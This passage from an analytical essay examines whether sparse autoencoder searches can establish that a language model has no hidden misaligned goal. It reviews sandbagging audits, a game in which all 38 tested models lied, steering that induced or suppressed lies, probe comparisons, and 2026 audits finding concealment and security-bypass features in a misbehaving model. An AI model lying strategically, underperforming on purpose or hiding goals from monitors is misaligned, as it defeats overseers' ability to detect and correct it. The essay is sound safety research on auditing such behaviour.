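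We can put these success rates into the earlier Bayes' rule calculation in place of the illustrative numbers. If the prior probability of a hidden aim is 10% and a search finds such aims 58% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 4.5%. With chat alone, it falls to 6.7%. These figures are too favourable to the search. The agent knew there was something to find and always gave ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure whether it could recognise a model with no hidden aim. More capable agents may make better use of the same latents, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

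Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models. In their game, a team had to find which of five models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. In the first phase, the team caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. It had no SAEs during the game, so splitting and absorption cannot explain its mistakes. The researchers tried SAEs afterwards, when everyone knew the answers. They saw some promise but did not count this as strong evidence that SAEs would have let the team win.

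### Deception latents that stayed silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents labelled as related to deception fire when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model receives the role of the hidden leader and a transcript of five rounds that it supposedly played. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the model will probably lose if it tells the truth.

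All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in 2 of 10 trials.

They examined latents in only a few of these models. For Gemma 2, they searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". A latent for secrecy fired reliably when the model lied. Four others, with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", did not fire in most cases.

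In Llama 3.3 70B, researchers steered more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and hidden agendas. Turning a single latent down as far as possible never stopped the model from lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. Turning down three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the answers much less coherent. Turning up a latent for people who fall for tricks could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

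These results are a reason not to rely on latents' labels, but they do not show how often a deception latent fails to fire when a model deceives. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how often each latent fired, or whether it fired less when a model told the truth. They had no computing budget and lost some of their records when a service closed. Their prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so a model might have represented its false answer as a good move in a game instead of as deception. In that case, a deception latent could be correctly labelled and still not fire.

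Splitting could also have produced a separate latent for bluffing in games, with a label that a search for "deception" would not find. Or absorption could have moved the direction for deception into a latent for this kind of game. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested neither possibility. To show absorption, they would have needed a probe and ablations like those in the first-letter study. They suspect that the labels are inaccurate, or that the model computes its lies in a way that no single latent captures.

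The labels are a plausible cause because labellers work from the texts on which a latent fires, and a text about deception is different from an act of deception. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem with latents that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted a few words associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and 90% of the latents fired. Many latents that seem to track a kind of thinking may therefore track its vocabulary. The false statement "I am a Liberal" contains no vocabulary of deceit, so a latent that tracks such vocabulary may not fire when a model produces it.

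DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of active latents differed between answers in which it made the trade and answers in which it refused. But the most distinctive latents in a related SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model included one for quantity fields in structured data, so the pattern may only reflect how the text of a share order differs from the text of a refusal.

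*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives better evidence that an SAE's latents retain information about lying. It compares classifiers that detect deception from the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B with classifiers that use SAE latents from the same layer. The classifiers using latents did about as well on most data sets, though usually slightly worse. Someone with labelled examples of lies can therefore find the signal across many latents, even if they would miss it by reading the latents' labels one at a time.

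### Latents against ordinary probes

When labelled examples are available, it is simpler to train a linear probe on the original activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared such probes with probes on SAE latents across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

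The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to ordinary methods would improve performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and then tested it on another. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test examples was slightly lower than when they chose from ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, where the researchers had expected them to be most useful.

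The probes also tended to do worse than ordinary ones when the inputs changed. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent scored 0.99 in English on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations it scored 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active in English and did not activate at all in French.

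Someone who tested this latent only in English would have had good reason to trust it. Splitting, with separate latents for the same concept in different languages, is a likely explanation. But Kantamneni and colleagues did not report a French counterpart or test whether another latent had absorbed the concept. The latent may also never have represented anything more general than the English phrase.

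They also found a latent that distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would have concluded that the dictionary had no such latent. A miss like this can happen without splitting or absorption, because the latent fired correctly and the label was wrong.

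Eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, gave similar results. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absorption may still be a problem for a person watching a single latent, who can't use other latents to fill its gaps as a probe that reads 16 latents can.

Ordinary probes have done well on some tests of deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, probes correctly pointed to deception in one underperforming model. But the opposing team had given some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which caused false alarms.

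### Is an absence claim discovery or detection?

Before they proposed the theory of atomic features, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg wrote *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) with two colleagues. The paper argues that these negative results come from tasks in which the concept is known in advance, such as detecting basketball players or making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs do better when the concept is what researchers are trying to find, for example when they want to know which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

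Probes do better than SAEs at detection. A simple explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, which a classifier that uses those activations still has. For discovery, there are no labelled examples to train a probe on, but an SAE provides a list of candidate features that is short enough to sort and detailed enough to be useful.

Unreliable latents also do less harm in discovery than in detection, where every case that a latent misses is an error in the result. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, but it fires on only some of those headlines. Researchers can still label every headline as about protests or not, and test the idea without the SAE.

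The distinction fits most of the evidence here. Wang and colleagues used an SAE to discover which latents had changed, then confirmed their role by steering. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to detect a concept they had already named, and the labelled latents mostly failed. The distinction is not sharp, though. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs will become useful for known concepts, and Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to make a discovery that did not really require one. A latent for ungrammatical sentences led them to suspect errors in a well-known language data set, and the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of its labels. An ordinary probe identified the same errors.

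To show that a model has no misaligned goal, a search has to be open-ended, as in discovery, because the inspector does not know what the goal would be. It also needs the high recall of a good detector, because a missed goal would make the conclusion wrong. Discovery can tolerate errors because researchers can check the concepts that the SAE finds, but they cannot check a goal that it misses.

The successes of SAEs in discovery are a good reason to use them to look for goals that nobody has thought of, but little reason to conclude that a model has no hidden goal when a search finds none.

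### How audits in 2026 describe finding nothing

Anthropic has used SAE features in several of its assessments, but its stated conclusion about goals is narrower than a claim that no misaligned-goal feature exists. A heading in its February 2026 risk report reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". This wording allows for misaligned goals that are incoherent or not dangerous, and it means that the model is misaligned in some contexts. The heading comes from the general alignment assessment. Anthropic lists its interpretability work separately, as "exploratory" investigations, among its reasons for thinking that the model could not have undermined that assessment, so the conclusion about goals does not appear to rest on a search through features.

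The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published assessment of that model, is similarly cautious about method. It says that Anthropic "experimented with" SAE features and other interpretability methods "as practical tools for investigating model behavior". This wording doesn't imply that the researchers had found all of the features.

*Section 4a*, an independent summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives the result as "No coherent misaligned goals found; but non-negligible risks remain". The word "found" limits the statement to what the search turned up. The heading in the February report has no such word and, read alone, means that the goals do not exist.

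*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that Anthropic's tools detected features for concealment and strategic manipulation while Mythos Preview was misbehaving. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the independent summary, lists labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion" from an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

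These findings are compatible with the conclusion that the model has no coherent misaligned goal, since a model can represent concealment during one action without having such a goal. They also look better for features than the silent latents in "The Secret Agenda" do, but the two are hard to compare, because examples of misbehaviour in which the right latents fired don't show how often those latents stayed silent during other misbehaviour. According to *Section 4a*, the techniques "regularly" reveal such representations, which is encouraging but is not a recall rate. These statements also don't show whether splitting or absorption caused any misses.

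Seth and Sankarapu point out that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They argue that behavioural tests cannot provide it, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. Searching a dictionary that has no latent for the objective also gives the same result whether or not the model has that objective.

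They recommend adding three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, which replaces part of the model's activity with activity from another input to see how the output changes. Their recommendations do not include a complete list of features, and they do not think interpretability can yet close the gap by itself. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by comparing a model before and after training. This method works best when the earlier version is known to be safe, since a goal it already had might not show up as a change.
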